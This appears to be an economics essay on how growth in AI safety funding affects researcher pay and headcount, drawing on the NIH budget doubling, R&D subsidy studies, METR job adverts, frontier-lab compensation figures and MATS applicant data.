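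The budget grew by 3% in 2004 and 2.2% in 2005, then stopped growing. By 2007 its purchasing power was 10.9% below the 2004 level, according to the biomedical index. The number of grants fell, but applications kept rising because scientists who feared losing their laboratories applied more often. The share of new R01 proposals funded on first submission fell from 17.0% in 2003 to 7.9% in 2006. Laboratories came under pressure to cut staff, and NIH's own research programme lost 9% of its principal investigators, the scientists who lead projects.

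Young scientists' difficulties began before the NIH budget doubled. The average age at which researchers won their first R01 grant rose from 35.2 in 1970 to 42.9 in 2005. Freeman and Van Reenen do not blame the doubling for that trend, but they criticize NIH for not using the extra money to reverse it.

They compare the episode to a firm that builds new factories too quickly. If the cost of disruption rises more than proportionately with the speed of expansion, setting up five laboratories at once costs more than five times as much as setting up one. In that case, a funder that wants a permanently larger field will get more research for its money by expanding the field steadily. They also suggest that each grant include a contribution to a reserve that universities could use to support researchers when budgets level off.

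### Later estimates

Studies of business research have found wage effects of various sizes, partly because they measure different things. *The effectiveness of subsidies revisited* (Wolff and Reinthaler, 2008) compared subsidies across the OECD countries, which are mostly rich, and found that business research spending rose by about 20% more than research employment did. If a subsidy increased the number of researchers by 10%, spending would rise by about 12%, so judging the subsidy by spending would overstate its effect by a fifth. The working-paper version put the gap at 20% to 30%, close to the bottom of Goolsbee's range.

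Wolff and Reinthaler inferred the rise in wages from the gap between spending and employment. The same gap would appear if firms bought more equipment per researcher or hired more senior people, without any rise in pay for the same job. The true effect on wages could therefore be smaller than they estimated.

Lokshin and Mohnen (2012), in *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?*, studied a Dutch scheme that covers part of R&D workers' wages through the tax system. Using data on firms from 1997 to 2004, they estimated that a 10% increase in the fraction of the wage the scheme covers raises R&D wages by 2% in the short run and 2.4% in the long run. Raises of this size can take up much of the added subsidy. If the scheme covered 20% of wages and its share rose by a tenth, to 22%, the employer would gain €2 for every €100 of pay, and a 2% raise would pass all of it on to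 the workers. If the share started at 40%, it would rise to 44%, the employer would gain €4, and a 2% raise would pass on half.

The Dutch estimate also reflects a different process from Goolsbee's. Lokshin and Mohnen modelled wage-sharing, in which workers get part of their employer's gains. This can happen even if the subsidy is too small to affect the national market for scientists. A market-wide rise in pay would largely go undetected in a comparison between firms, especially one that controls for the business cycle, as did an earlier study of the scheme, *Wage effects of R&D tax incentives* (Lokshin and Mohnen, 2008). The two effects could therefore add together.

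Funding can also raise pay for a reason that has little to do with a shortage of scientists. Howell and Brown (2023), whose work Fornaro summarises, found that employees' earnings grew faster at small firms that won research grants from the US Department of Energy. Existing staff accounted for the effect, and those who had been there longest gained most. Howell and Brown's explanation is that the firms had been short of cash and had paid people less than their work was worth, then made up for it once the money came.

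Higher wages clearly do not absorb all the extra funding. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, examined major changes in the research budgets of five US agencies since the Second World War. Increases in non-defence budgets led to more innovation and, in the long run, to higher business productivity. According to Fornaro, the productivity gains took more than eight years to appear. Fieldhouse and Mertens found no similar effect for defence research. They attribute the difference to the larger share of basic research in non-defence budgets, but it is also consistent with Goolsbee's finding that defence money raised pay most.

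### Applying this to AI safety

Goolsbee's 30% to 50% estimate is a poor forecast for AI safety, mainly because safety funders account for a much smaller share of AI spending than the US government did of R&D spending. By Clancy's figures, the government spent more than $2 on R&D for every private dollar in 1964, and still about 75 cents in 1990, so it could move the pay of a whole profession. Safety funders expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, while Anthropic alone raised $81.3 billion from its share sale in November. Doubling safety grants should have almost no effect on AI researchers' pay in general.

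Safety nonprofits are more like Goolsbee's computer manufacturers, which had to match pay that defence contractors had driven up. A version of Goolsbee's comparison between occupations could help separate the effect of the labs' hiring from the effect of safety grants. If pay rose faster for safety researchers than for other machine-learning researchers with similar skills and experience, safety funding would be a plausible cause, though the labs' hiring for their own safety teams might be the cause instead.

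Goolsbee's estimate is more relevant to senior safety researchers, who are scarce and take years to train. The job market for junior researchers may be more like the one for petroleum engineers. Safety training programmes are much shorter than a doctorate and can draw on a far larger population of programmers and machine-learning graduates, so supply could respond even faster than it did in the oil industry. The NIH doubling led to a similar imbalance between junior and senior researchers, with many more postdocs but hardly any more people to lead laboratories.

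Romer's argument for funding training is weaker for a small funder than for a government. He wanted more scientists in the private sector, so a graduate who joined any research firm counted as a success. A safety donor benefits mainly from trainees who stay in safety work, and the extra graduates it funds will be too few to lower pay at frontier labs.

Some raises at safety nonprofits may also resemble those at Howell and Brown's small firms. A nonprofit that paid its first employees poorly while money was scarce might raise their salaries when a large grant arrives, even if no rival has tried to hire them. Its accounts wouldn't show whether it raised salaries for this reason or in response to competition, but this kind of raise should happen only once.

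A stall in safety funding would probably harm the field differently than the NIH stall harmed biomedicine. Postdocs there had few academic posts to move into, and laboratory heads submitted more grant applications. Safety researchers whose grants ran out could move to a frontier lab, often for more money, as long as the labs were still hiring. They would lose less than the postdocs did, but nonprofits might have to pay more to get them back.

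## Pay at safety nonprofits and at frontier labs

METR now offers its researchers base salaries about as high as those at frontier labs. But labs also give staff shares, which raise average total compensation (salary, bonus and the yearly value of shares) to roughly three times what METR offers. Evidence on nonprofit pay comes from tax returns, which cover only a few people and appear a year or more late, and from job adverts, which show the pay offered to new recruits.

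### Tax returns

To benchmark its own salaries, MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers, collected the pay that AI safety and effective altruism organisations declared on their Form 990s for 2019 to 2023. The most common pay in 2023 was about $178,000. The median and mean were probably somewhat higher, because a few people earned far more than the rest. The figures roughly followed a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of pay forms a bell curve. If that curve had a standard deviation of 0.4, which is only a plausible guess, the median was about $209,000 and the mean about $226,000.

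These figures overstate what most staff earned. A charity must report the pay of its officers, directors, trustees and key employees, but it reports the pay of only its five highest-paid other staff, and only if they earn more than $100,000. For example, if a charity has 20 staff whose salaries run from $80,000 to $270,000 in steps of $10,000, the median salary is $175,000. If the director earns the most, the return lists the director and the next five people, whose median salary is $245,000.

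MATS judged that the missing salaries below $100,000 made little difference to the yearly medians, because the most common salary was far above that threshold. That reasoning doesn't address the limit of five, which leaves out most researchers at larger charities, including many who earn well over $100,000. A smaller error in the opposite direction comes from including Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), whose best-paid staff probably worked for an associated company that does not file the form.

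MATS also found large differences in pay between organisations of similar size. Redwood Research and FAR.AI, for example, paid quite different amounts for equivalent roles. MATS suspected this was mainly because of differences in funding, though inconsistent pay policies may have contributed.

A tax return can also make someone look underpaid if they joined partway through the year. OpenAI filed as a nonprofit in its early days, and MIT Technology Review's *AI experts’ salaries are topping $1 million* reports that it paid one leading researcher more than $1.9 million in 2016. Another, Ian Goodfellow, received over $800,000 for only part of that year. OpenAI spent $11 million in its first year, including more than $7 million on salaries and benefits. As a nonprofit, OpenAI was therefore matching industry pay for a few AI researchers long before the current surge in safety funding. MATS left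 OpenAI out of its data because it did not regard OpenAI as a safety nonprofit.

No return yet covers the surge of 2026, so job adverts are a better guide to recent pay.

### METR's job adverts

METR has published salary ranges for research jobs since about the end of 2023. It offered research scientists between $158,000 and $365,000 in an undated advert from that time or soon after. By May 2024 it was offering research engineers up to $420,000 and was prepared to pay $555,000 for a manager to run the production of its evaluations (tests of what AI models can do).

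| Role at METR | Date of advert | Salary range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research scientist | Late 2023 or 2024 | $158,000–365,000 | $261,500 |
| Research engineer | By May 2024 | $180,000–420,000 | $300,000 |
| Evaluation production manager | By May 2024 | $209,000–555,000 | $382,000 |
| Research stream lead | By December 2025 | $250,000–450,000 | $350,000 |
| Member of technical staff, research | March 2026 | $250,000–450,000 | $350,000 |
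| Member of technical staff | March 2026 | $285,548–503,116 | $394,332 |
| Member of technical staff, evaluation execution | August 2026 | $286,000–503,000 | $394,500 |

Between the first research scientist advert and the higher of the two March 2026 ranges, the bottom of the pay range rose by 81%, the midpoint by 51% and the top by 38%. But the jobs have different requirements. The earlier advert required applicants to have played a major part in at least one machine-learning project. For its *Member of Technical Staff* role, METR is looking for someone who knows how frontier research succeeds and fails and who can lead large projects from start to finish.

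METR had also merged its adverts for research engineers, research scientists and research stream leads into one, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, which first offered $250,000 to $450,000. METR had offered the same range in December 2025 to stream leads, the most senior of the merged roles. In November, the job site Rise estimated almost the same pay for a senior research engineer or scientist at METR. METR therefore seems to have put everyone on its senior pay scale, either because it had stopped looking for junior staff or because it had decided to pay them more.

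The change from $250,000–450,000 to $285,548–503,116 is better evidence of a raise, because both ranges come from March 2026 adverts for the merged role. METR appears to have raised the scale by 14% at the bottom and 12% at the top within a few weeks, and it was still using the higher range in August, in its advert for *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*. The midpoint has risen 51% since the first research scientist advert. It rose 34% up to the merger, much of which may reflect seniority, and then a further 13%, which probably does not.

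The increase to March 2026 is smaller, at 31%, if measured from the midpoint of the research engineer's range, which was $300,000 in May 2024. If pay across the economy grew by 4% a year in that time, the increase beyond that is about 22%, and an unknown part of it is due to the change in seniority. But the upper limit of the evaluation manager's range in 2024 was already 10% above the upper limit for researchers in 2026, so METR was willing to pay more than half a million dollars for that role before most of the new safety grants arrived.

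Advertised ranges don't show where in the range people are hired. In another copy of its *Member of Technical Staff, Research* listing, METR writes that it is "open to exploring paying much higher than this stated range" for exceptional researchers. The ranges also cover only base salary. METR's *Careers* page lists health insurance, 21 weeks of parental leave, and a retirement contribution that matches the employee's own, up to 8% of salary.

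METR's pay scale is probably nearer the top of the sector than the middle, because it hires in Berkeley, close to the labs' offices, and needs people who have worked with the most advanced models. An organisation that hires policy analysts in Washington or recent graduates in London would have little reason to copy it.

### What ordinary lab staff earn

METR says on its careers page that its base salaries are "competitive with top AI labs", and the available figures support this. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic was advertising base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers, a senior rank at technology companies. METR's range starts a little lower and ends almost $100,000 higher.

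The labs pay much more in shares. OpenAI's share-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025 across a workforce of about 4,000, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by Fortune (2026). That comes to about $6 billion, more than ten times what the funders on Manifund's list gave to AI safety in the same year. OpenAI also gave one-off bonuses to research and engineering staff, in some cases worth several million dollars each, according to a Journal report cited by CTech.

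Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on employee compensation in the third quarter of 2026, according to its updated prospectus, the document a company publishes for investors before listing its shares. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, calculated that this was $106,920 per employee per month. Over a year that would be about $1.28 million each. The total and the average imply a workforce of roughly 5,300, so the average includes many people in sales, legal work and administration.

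OpenAI's British subsidiary is smaller and spends more per employee. It employed an average of 110 people in 2025 and spent £258 million on them. Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, breaks this down into £87.3 million of wages and salaries, £168 million of shares, and a small remainder for pensions and other benefits. Wages and salaries averaged about £794,000 per person, so far above advertised base salaries that they probably include large cash bonuses. Salary and shares together averaged £1.1 million in 2024, less than half the 2025 average of about £2.3 million, according to a Guardian report summarised in 凤凰网's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026).

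| Group | Period | What the figure covers | Yearly amount per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff software engineers | August 2026 | Advertised base salary | $320,000–405,000 |
| All OpenAI staff | 2025 | Shares only | $1.5 million |
| All Anthropic staff | Third quarter of 2026 | Employee compensation | $1.28 million |
| OpenAI's UK staff | 2025 | Total staff costs | £2.3 million (about $3.1 million) |

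These averages differ from an ordinary researcher's pay because they include salespeople and administrators, who usually earn less, and a few stars, who earn much more. If 20 of OpenAI's 4,000 employees each received $50 million in shares, those grants would account for $250,000 of the $1.5 million average. The London office also employs sales, marketing and government affairs staff, but the largest packages there go to researchers.

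Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) estimates that most researchers at frontier labs earn on the order of a million dollars a year. It bases this on pay that mid-level OpenAI researchers reported on the website Levels.fyi. The figure is rough and relies on voluntary reports, but it is of the same order as Anthropic's average.

Accounts can also understate what shares are eventually worth. Companies generally record a share award at its value when they grant it and spread the cost over the years the employee must stay to receive it. Someone who joined a lab when it was valued at a tenth of today's price may therefore have received shares now worth ten times the recorded amount. A replacement hired at today's price has had no such gain, and their shares could fall in value.

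### Comparing two offers

A researcher offered the middle of METR's 2026 range would earn a base salary of about $394,000, 9% more than the $362,500 at the middle of Anthropic's range for staff software engineers.

The Anthropic package is larger in total, despite its lower base salary. METR would match the researcher's retirement contributions, which US tax rules limit to $24,500 in 2026 (more for people over 50), so the match adds at most that much. If the Anthropic package is worth the company's average of $1.28 million, about $920,000 of it is on top of base salary.

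| | METR | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Base salary | $394,000 | $362,500 |
| Retirement match | $24,500 | – |
| Shares and everything else | – | $920,000 |
| Total | about $419,000 | about $1.28 million |

The lab's offer is worth about three times as much. The comparison slightly favours the lab, because Anthropic's average includes health insurance and other benefits, while METR's total omits the ones it provides. Including them might add a few tens of thousands of dollars to METR's total, too little to change the result. Even at the top of METR's range, the lab's total would be about 2.4 times as large.

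Shares are not equivalent to cash, though. In *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, a Chinese commentary on AI pay, 宁 (2026) points out that wages arrive every month, while an option in a private company is worth only what the next investors say until somebody offers cash for it. Anthropic stated in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, that its shares had never had a public market. They now trade, but the lock-up still stops most staff from selling the bulk of theirs, and OpenAI has yet to list. Google DeepMind employees, by contrast, can sell shares as they receive them because its parent company, Alphabet, has been listed for two decades.

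If the researcher counts the $920,000 at half its stated value, to allow for a fall in the share price and the delay in selling, the lab's offer is worth about $820,000, still nearly twice METR's. The two offers would be equal only if the researcher valued everything beyond base salary at about 6% of the stated amount, so an applicant who chooses METR must care about something other than pay.

Matching frontier labs' total compensation would cost a funder far more than matching their base salaries. Raising a nonprofit researcher's pay from $419,000 to $1.28 million would triple the cost of the post, and the whole increase would have to be in cash because a charity has no shares to offer.

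### Offers to star researchers

In mid-2025, reports circulated that Meta was offering leading researchers signing bonuses of up to $100 million to join its new superintelligence laboratory. According to 宁, OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly confirmed that Meta was making offers. Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann also said the offers were real and called them cheap for what such people can add to a company. Meta spokesman Andy Stone denied that anybody had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the number combined several kinds of pay. Both accounts could be true, since a package worth $100 million over several years need not include a large upfront payment. Kabir mentions a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion for a researcher who left Meta in September 2026 after a year.

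Epoch AI's essay puts the yearly pay of these stars at over $30 million, against about $50,000 for a postdoc. The essay explains this gap by the economist Sherwin Rosen's "superstar effect", in which small differences in quality produce large differences in pay when two conditions hold. One person's work must be able to reach a very large market, and employers must be unable to replace one excellent person with several good ones. Among US actors, who meet both conditions, someone at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times the median, compared with 1.4 times among truck drivers, who meet neither.

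Researchers at frontier labs also meet both conditions. An improvement to ChatGPT's underlying model reaches almost a billion users at once. Labs have too little compute to test every idea, so they need people who can choose the right experiments. Epoch AI imagines a lab that can run ten large experiments. A star researcher learns something useful from three of them, and a very good one from two. Hiring a second very good researcher adds little if they would get the same two insights.

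The third insight is worth more to a larger employer. If it raises a product's value by 0.1%, it is worth $100 million to a company whose product is worth $100 billion, but only $100,000 to one whose product is worth $100 million. The smaller company therefore cannot sensibly match the larger one's offer for the same star.

The essay gives other reasons for high pay. Labs see themselves as racing for an enormous prize, so they will spend heavily to improve their chances slightly. Senior researchers also know the results of expensive experiments that rivals have not run, and many of them manage teams. The essay emphasises a defensive motive, in which an employer bids according to what it would lose if a competitor got the researcher. It predicts that the premium will shrink once the race ends or something else becomes the bottleneck.

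Safety nonprofits cannot match these bids. A better method for detecting dishonest models could also benefit a billion users, but the nonprofit that develops it earns no revenue from them with which to pay the researcher. A donor could still decide that the benefit justifies the price, but at $30 million a year, one star researcher would cost nearly as much as the $35 million or more that Coefficient is giving Redwood each year.

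Epoch AI's argument is somewhat reassuring for donors. If a star researcher earns a hundred times as much as another without being anywhere near a hundred times better, a nonprofit that loses someone to a very large offer loses much less research than the offer suggests. The loss could still be serious if nobody else has the same judgement about which experiments to run.

### Lab demand or safety budgets

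METR raised its pay at a time when safety grants and lab pay were both growing quickly, so timing alone can't identify the cause.

The labs are a more likely cause of a general rise in pay than growth in grants, because their budgets are far larger. Anthropic spent almost as much on staff in one quarter as the funders on Manifund's list expected to give in all of 2026. METR's pay limit for its evaluation manager was also already $555,000 in 2024, before most of the growth in grants.

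But lab demand cannot easily explain why Redwood and FAR.AI, two safety nonprofits of similar size, paid people in equivalent roles so differently. Both could hire from the same pool of people and faced the same outside offers. If MATS is right that differences in funding were the main reason, an organisation's own budget affects what it pays, as it did at Howell and Brown's grant-winning firms. The nonprofits' staff may also have differed in experience, which job titles on a tax return would not show.

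Another approach is to compare pay for researchers and operations staff, assuming that labs compete harder for researchers. METR's adverts allow a rough comparison. In 2024, its *Head of People* advert offered $275,000 to $315,000, or about $180,000 to $240,000 for a less senior candidate with a narrower job. What appears to be a later advert, for an *Operations Lead* to run finance, payroll and legal matters, offered $181,000 to $240,000. Pay for a mid-level operations job therefore hardly changed, while the bottom of the range for research staff rose from $180,000 in May 2024 to $250,000 in December 2025.

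This fits the idea that the labs drove up researchers' pay, but it fits a grant-funded expansion equally well. Experienced researchers are the scarcer group, so the effect should be the same whoever is bidding for them. The comparison also involves different jobs, and both operations adverts seem to predate the March 2026 raise.

Labs also compete for other staff. LinkedIn counted 91% more job adverts related to AI safety in the past year, according to InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026). The article uses "AI safety" broadly, to include work such as protecting children online. Anthropic was offering up to $285,000 for an analyst who enforces its usage policies, and Google up to $239,000 for a child safety policy strategist, plus shares and a bonus of up to 20%. A policy researcher at a nonprofit may have the skills for jobs like these, so if policy pay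 at nonprofits rises, lab demand could be the cause there too.

Lab demand and larger nonprofit budgets also work together to raise pay. When lab demand raises pay, nonprofits with fixed budgets have to let staff go, as in the hypothetical pool of 10,000 researchers. Larger budgets allow them to keep those people, which pushes pay up a little further. Lab demand can therefore largely determine a salary even when a nonprofit needs a grant to pay it.

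METR expanded as well as raising pay. It had about 20 staff when it published *Technical Recruiter*, an undated advert for its first dedicated recruiter. By August 2026 it had 35 and was still struggling to hire, according to a Business Insider report relayed in 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). If its pay rose by between 31% and 51% over the same period, the apparent supply elasticity is about 1.4 to 2.0, close to the median of 1.9 that Caldwell and colleagues found for single employers. However, labs were raising their own offers all the while, so METR had to pay more just to stay as competitive as before, and the true elasticity could be considerably higher. Some of the increase in pay also reflects seniority.

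A better test would use a job that safety funders need and labs mostly do not, possibly grantmaking. Very few people make grants in AI safety, and they have become much more valuable as there is more money to give away. If their pay rose faster than that of global health grantmakers with similar experience, safety budgets would be the likely cause. The test would be less reliable for the most qualified technical grantmakers, who could work at a lab instead.

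## Whether safety employers gain new people or bid for the same ones

METR had about 35 staff in August 2026 and wanted many more. Its founder Beth Barnes, who used to work at OpenAI, told Business Insider that METR could raise the money it needed but was held back by a lack of suitable people, according to 金融界. Pay of up to $503,000 for technical posts had not ended the shortage. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said the shortage limited how many questions the team could study, and that he would be very happy if the field grew tenfold.

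Organisations that want to audit the labs expect similar trouble hiring. A bill in Massachusetts would require yearly checks on whether AI companies follow their own safety practices, plus an independent assessment of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reports that too few people have the skills to staff such a system, and that training more may take longer than many expect. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that designs standards for audits, told Irwin that the challenge would not be "insurmountable" but would need a concerted effort. If the bill passes, auditors will compete with METR for the same specialists, even if donors don't increase their funding.

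Government institutes, which by Alexander Berger's account have struggled to retain staff, lose experience each time somebody leaves, even if they refill every post.

People who run or promote these organisations have some reason to stress the shortage, since doing so has no downside for them and may attract applicants. But METR's claim that money is not the limit is more believable because it goes against METR's interest in raising funds.

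### What an unfilled post can mean

A post can stay empty at high pay because the supply of workers is inelastic, because the employer has a very high standard, or because it recruits slowly. Researchers could use hiring records to distinguish these causes.

| Cause | What the records would show | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Inelastic supply | Few qualified applicants, and hardly any more after a raise | Training, or recruiting from other fields |
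| High hiring standard | Many applicants, few of whom pass the work tests | Better supervision for weaker candidates, or a lower standard |
| Slow recruitment | Enough people pass, but months go by before they start | More recruiters and managers |

The causes overlap. An employer with a high standard faces a small pool, and supply within a small pool tends to be inelastic.

An employer that reports a talent shortage may also mean that it cannot find people at the pay it currently offers. If METR had to offer $50,000 more a year to attract new hires and matched that for its 35 existing staff, the raises alone would cost $1.75 million a year. It could reasonably decide to leave the posts open and call this a talent shortage.

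METR's adverts are inconclusive. One of its research posts was still on a job board on 12 June, three months after METR had advertised it, but an employer that wants several people for the same role will leave the advert up after hiring the first. METR seems to have raised pay by 12% to 14% in March, but the shortage had not ended by August. That is weak evidence that METR wasn't simply paying too little, though labs were raising their offers as well.

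METR's president, Chris Painter, suggested another explanation in the same Business Insider report. He thought a clear system of regulation might lead more lab employees to join METR, even though it cannot offer shares, and that the field could then expand very quickly. If he is right, some qualified people are choosing to stay where they are, and a change in the law could bring in more of them than a raise would.

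To show whether it gains new people or bids for the same ones as other safety employers, METR would have to publish how many people applied, how many passed its tests, how many turned down an offer and where they went instead. MATS, the training programme, publishes most of this about its own applicants.

### Many beginners and few experienced researchers

MATS pairs new researchers with mentors for about three months. Its *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the number of applicants at each stage up to the offer of a place in summer 2026, and its *B2 — Stream–applicant matching* gives the number who accepted.

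| Stage | People | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | – |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90% |
| Scored well enough to apply to mentors | 804 | 40% |
| Invited to a work test or interview | 519 | 65% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor | 189 | 36% |
| Offered a place | 126 | 67% |
| Accepted | 108 | 86% |

MATS made offers to 5.7% of applicants, and most of those offered a place accepted. Pay did not keep MATS from filling its places. It remains unclear whether MATS rejected the other applicants because it had too few places or because they weren't good enough.

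The figures mostly suggest that the standard for applicants limits the number of offers. Mentors ranked 189 people, so making an offer to all of them would have meant only 50% more offers. Mentors with room for one or two fellows may not have ranked a tenth candidate, so 50% may be a low estimate. MATS also set the scoring stage to leave a number of applicants that mentors could realistically review, so it may have cut some good ones. But according to MATS's *Part B — 10.0 process & design questions*, mentors in the experimental research track, by far the largest, ranked almost no one from the bottom several tenths of applicants who passed that stage. Applicants who scored lower still would presumably have done no better.

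MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports that applications rose 87% in two years, from 1,184 for summer 2024 to 1,454 for summer 2025 and 2,210 for summer 2026. In 2026, 569 applicants said they had applied before, according to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, which leaves about 1,640 newcomers. That is at least 38% more newcomers than in 2024, even if every 2024 applicant was new.

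Mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of first-timers. Most of that gap arose before applicants reached the mentors. Returning applicants may have been stronger to begin with, or they may have learned something since their first attempt. If they learned, this year's rejected applicants are part of the supply for later years, and a supply elasticity measured over one year would be too low.

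Most MATS fellows stay in the field. MATS said in its summer 2026 call that 80% of those who finished before 2025 were working directly in AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded safety startups. Its website now gives 75% for everyone who finished before 2026, but this is a different group, so the lower figure does not necessarily mean that people are leaving. MATS has moved to three cohorts a year. If each brings in 108 people and 75% stay, the programme alone would supply about 240 researchers a year, nearly seven times METR's staff.

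Not everyone who goes through MATS is a net addition, meaning someone whose hiring increases the total amount of safety work. Some would have entered the field anyway, and the programme's selection process makes this more likely. Applicants with a reference from an AI safety organisation had better odds of being ranked than those without one. The scoring also counts an applicant's research skills in full if their experience is directly relevant, but at only 60% if it is distant. Research skills make up half the total, so an applicant with a distant background but otherwise full marks would score 80 out of 100.

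METR could therefore struggle to hire even while MATS turns away more than two thousand people. METR wants researchers who can lead a project with the most advanced models, and a three-month fellowship seldom produces one. Suppose the field has 100 people who can lead a team and each can manage three juniors. It then has 300 junior posts, and 240 new arrivals a year would fill them in fifteen months. After that, newcomers would have to wait for someone ahead of them to become a leader, which could take several years.

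Until then, training more juniors could make senior researchers more expensive. Employers with plenty of promising applicants gain more from each person who can supervise them, so they will bid more for supervisors. The doubling of the NIH budget left biomedicine with a similar imbalance.

MATS's supply of mentors looks healthier. For its Summer 2025 cohort, 115 people offered to mentor, and the programme used 57 of them for 98 fellows. For Summer 2026, it planned on 100 mentors for 120 fellows. But advising one fellow for a summer alongside another job is a far smaller commitment than managing a permanent team.

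Stipends can rise when applicants are plentiful. According to MATS, the stipend for its 12-week programme was $15,000 in 2026 and will be $19,200 in 2027, a 28% increase, even though the programme has more than 17 applicants per offer. MATS may want to attract the strongest applicants, or to keep good people from declining because they can't afford to come. A large number of applicants therefore does not prove that extra money would pay only for more places rather than higher stipends.

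### Headcount against funding

MATS took about 22% more fellows in summer 2026 than a year earlier, while Coefficient's safety commitments roughly tripled. That gap alone does not show that the supply of people is inelastic, or that most of the new money went into higher pay for people already in the field.

Several measures of funding growth are defensible, and they give very different elasticities. Suppose staff at grant-funded groups grew by 30% in 2026, an invented number that MATS's growth makes plausible. In the earlier model, all spending goes on pay, so pay per person equals spending divided by headcount.

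| Measure of spending growth | Growth in spending | Implied rise in pay | Apparent elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient's commitments, 2025 to 2026 | 185% | 119% | 0.3 |
| The same commitments, spent a year later | 109% | 61% | 0.6 |
| Staff spending alone, if it grew by 60% | 60% | 23% | 1.3 |

The first row cannot be right, because no evidence suggests that nonprofit pay more than doubled in a year. Spending in 2026 partly reflects commitments made in 2025, which were about twice those made in 2024, and some of the money goes to compute rather than staff.

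Even with perfect accounts, the ratio of headcount growth to funding growth would have other problems. A count of everyone in the field includes the labs' safety teams, which grants do not fund. Headcount can also rise because a training programme enlarged the pool, not because people responded to higher pay, and that would make supply look more elastic than it is. If the new people are mostly juniors, the average salary falls and hides raises for seniors. The ratio is therefore most useful as a warning sign. A funder would have good reason to worry if staff numbers stayed flat for two or three years after a large rise in actual salary spending.

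### Following a hire

Counting one employer's new staff can also overstate the field's growth, because most hires leave a vacancy somewhere else. Suppose METR creates a post and fills it with a researcher from a government institute. The institute replaces them with someone from a university group, and the group takes on a MATS graduate who used to write software for a bank. Three employers have each hired someone, probably all at higher pay than before, but the field has gained only one person, the MATS graduate.

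A simple calculation shows when such chains add people. Let s be the chance that an employer fills a vacancy from another safety employer, r the chance that it hires from outside the field, and q the chance that it gives up and leaves the post empty. The three add up to 1. On average, each new post then leads to

vacancies = 1 / (1 − s)
people added to the field = r / (r + q)

Suppose safety employers fill 60% of vacancies by hiring from each other (s = 0.6), fill 30% with people new to the field (r = 0.3) and give up on the other 10% (q = 0.1). Each hire from another safety employer leaves a vacancy there, so a new post causes an average of 2.5 vacancies, counting itself, and adds an average of 0.75 of a person to the field. If employers instead filled 10% with new people and gave up on 30%, a new post would still cause 2.5 vacancies but would add only 0.25 of a person. If they never gave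 up on a vacancy (q = 0), each new post would add exactly one person, however much they poached from each other.

The field can therefore grow even when employers poach from each other, but poaching is slow and disrupts other employers. In the example, 1.5 of the 2.5 vacancies are in posts that somebody left. If each takes four months to fill, other employers lose about six months of work, not counting the posts they abandon. The formula also leaves out experience. Chains usually end with a junior hire, so the field may gain only a beginner when METR hires a senior researcher.

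Barnes and a critic disagree about how much METR relies on other safety employers for staff. Barnes has said that only two or three of its staff had worked full-time on technical safety before they joined, and that METR tries not to pull people away from other good work. The critic named fourteen people on the staff list, including Barnes, who had been in or around AI safety for years and would probably have worked on a related project otherwise. Barnes conceded that the original claim was too strong, but replied that many of the fourteen had been students, part-time contractors, grantmakers or policy staff, and that METR had not made technical researchers noticeably scarcer.

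Barnes and the critic were mostly counting different things. Barnes counted people who had left a full-time technical safety job, which measures the vacancies METR caused directly. The critic counted people who would have done safety work anyway, and also thought that organisers and communicators were scarcer than technical researchers. The critic's count is a better measure of net additions, but it is harder to make. Someone METR hires halfway through a doctorate leaves no safety job vacant, but might still have joined another safety group a year later.

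The labs have drawn far more on experienced safety researchers. Barnes listed about thirty people at Anthropic who had spent years on safety elsewhere, roughly two thirds of them on safety teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. When a researcher moves from one lab's safety team to another, the total number of safety researchers stays the same, though the move could still matter if one lab uses the researcher's work better.

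Joe Carlsmith's move is harder to classify. Carlsmith, a philosopher who had written about AI risk at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient), joined Anthropic in late 2025 to work on the character of its Claude models. Anthropic would presumably have given that work to someone else had he stayed, so it gained the difference between his contribution and the next candidate's. Open Philanthropy lost the difference between his contribution and his replacement's, or all of his contribution if nobody took over the work. Headcounts don't measure these differences, which could well be larger than the effect of an average hire.

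People also move between funders and the groups they support. Ajeya Cotra, who led METR's May 2026 report on AI risks, came from Coefficient, and METR has also hired former grantmakers from Longview and Manifund. When a funder recruits from a nonprofit it supports, its grants there can achieve less. The move may still be worthwhile, because one more careful grantmaker could improve many projects. If funders give $1.85 billion in 2026 and employ 30 to 60 grantmakers, each handles $31 million to $62 million on average. But the nonprofit has to find a replacement, perhaps at higher pay, and can't easily complain to its main funder.

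### Bidding by impact

Some effective altruists argue that safety groups will keep raising pay even when nobody new enters the field. A commercial firm will not pay someone more than they bring in, but a charity can if its donors will pay up to what the good its staff do is worth to them. When two charities want the same researcher, each can justify outbidding the other.

Suppose a researcher would do safety work for $200,000 a year. A funder would value her work at $600,000 a year at one charity and $500,000 at another. If the charities bid against each other and she only cares about pay, the second drops out at $500,000 and the first hires her for slightly more. Without the bidding, either could have hired her for $200,000. The bidding raises her pay by about $300,000 but moves her to a job where the funder values her work at only $100,000 more.

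That is a bad deal for the donor, and it disadvantages new groups, which may have good ideas but cannot match the offers of established ones. The argument depends on both charities having money to spare. When funding was scarce, neither could afford to bid anywhere near $500,000, so a surge in grants could make such a bidding war possible.

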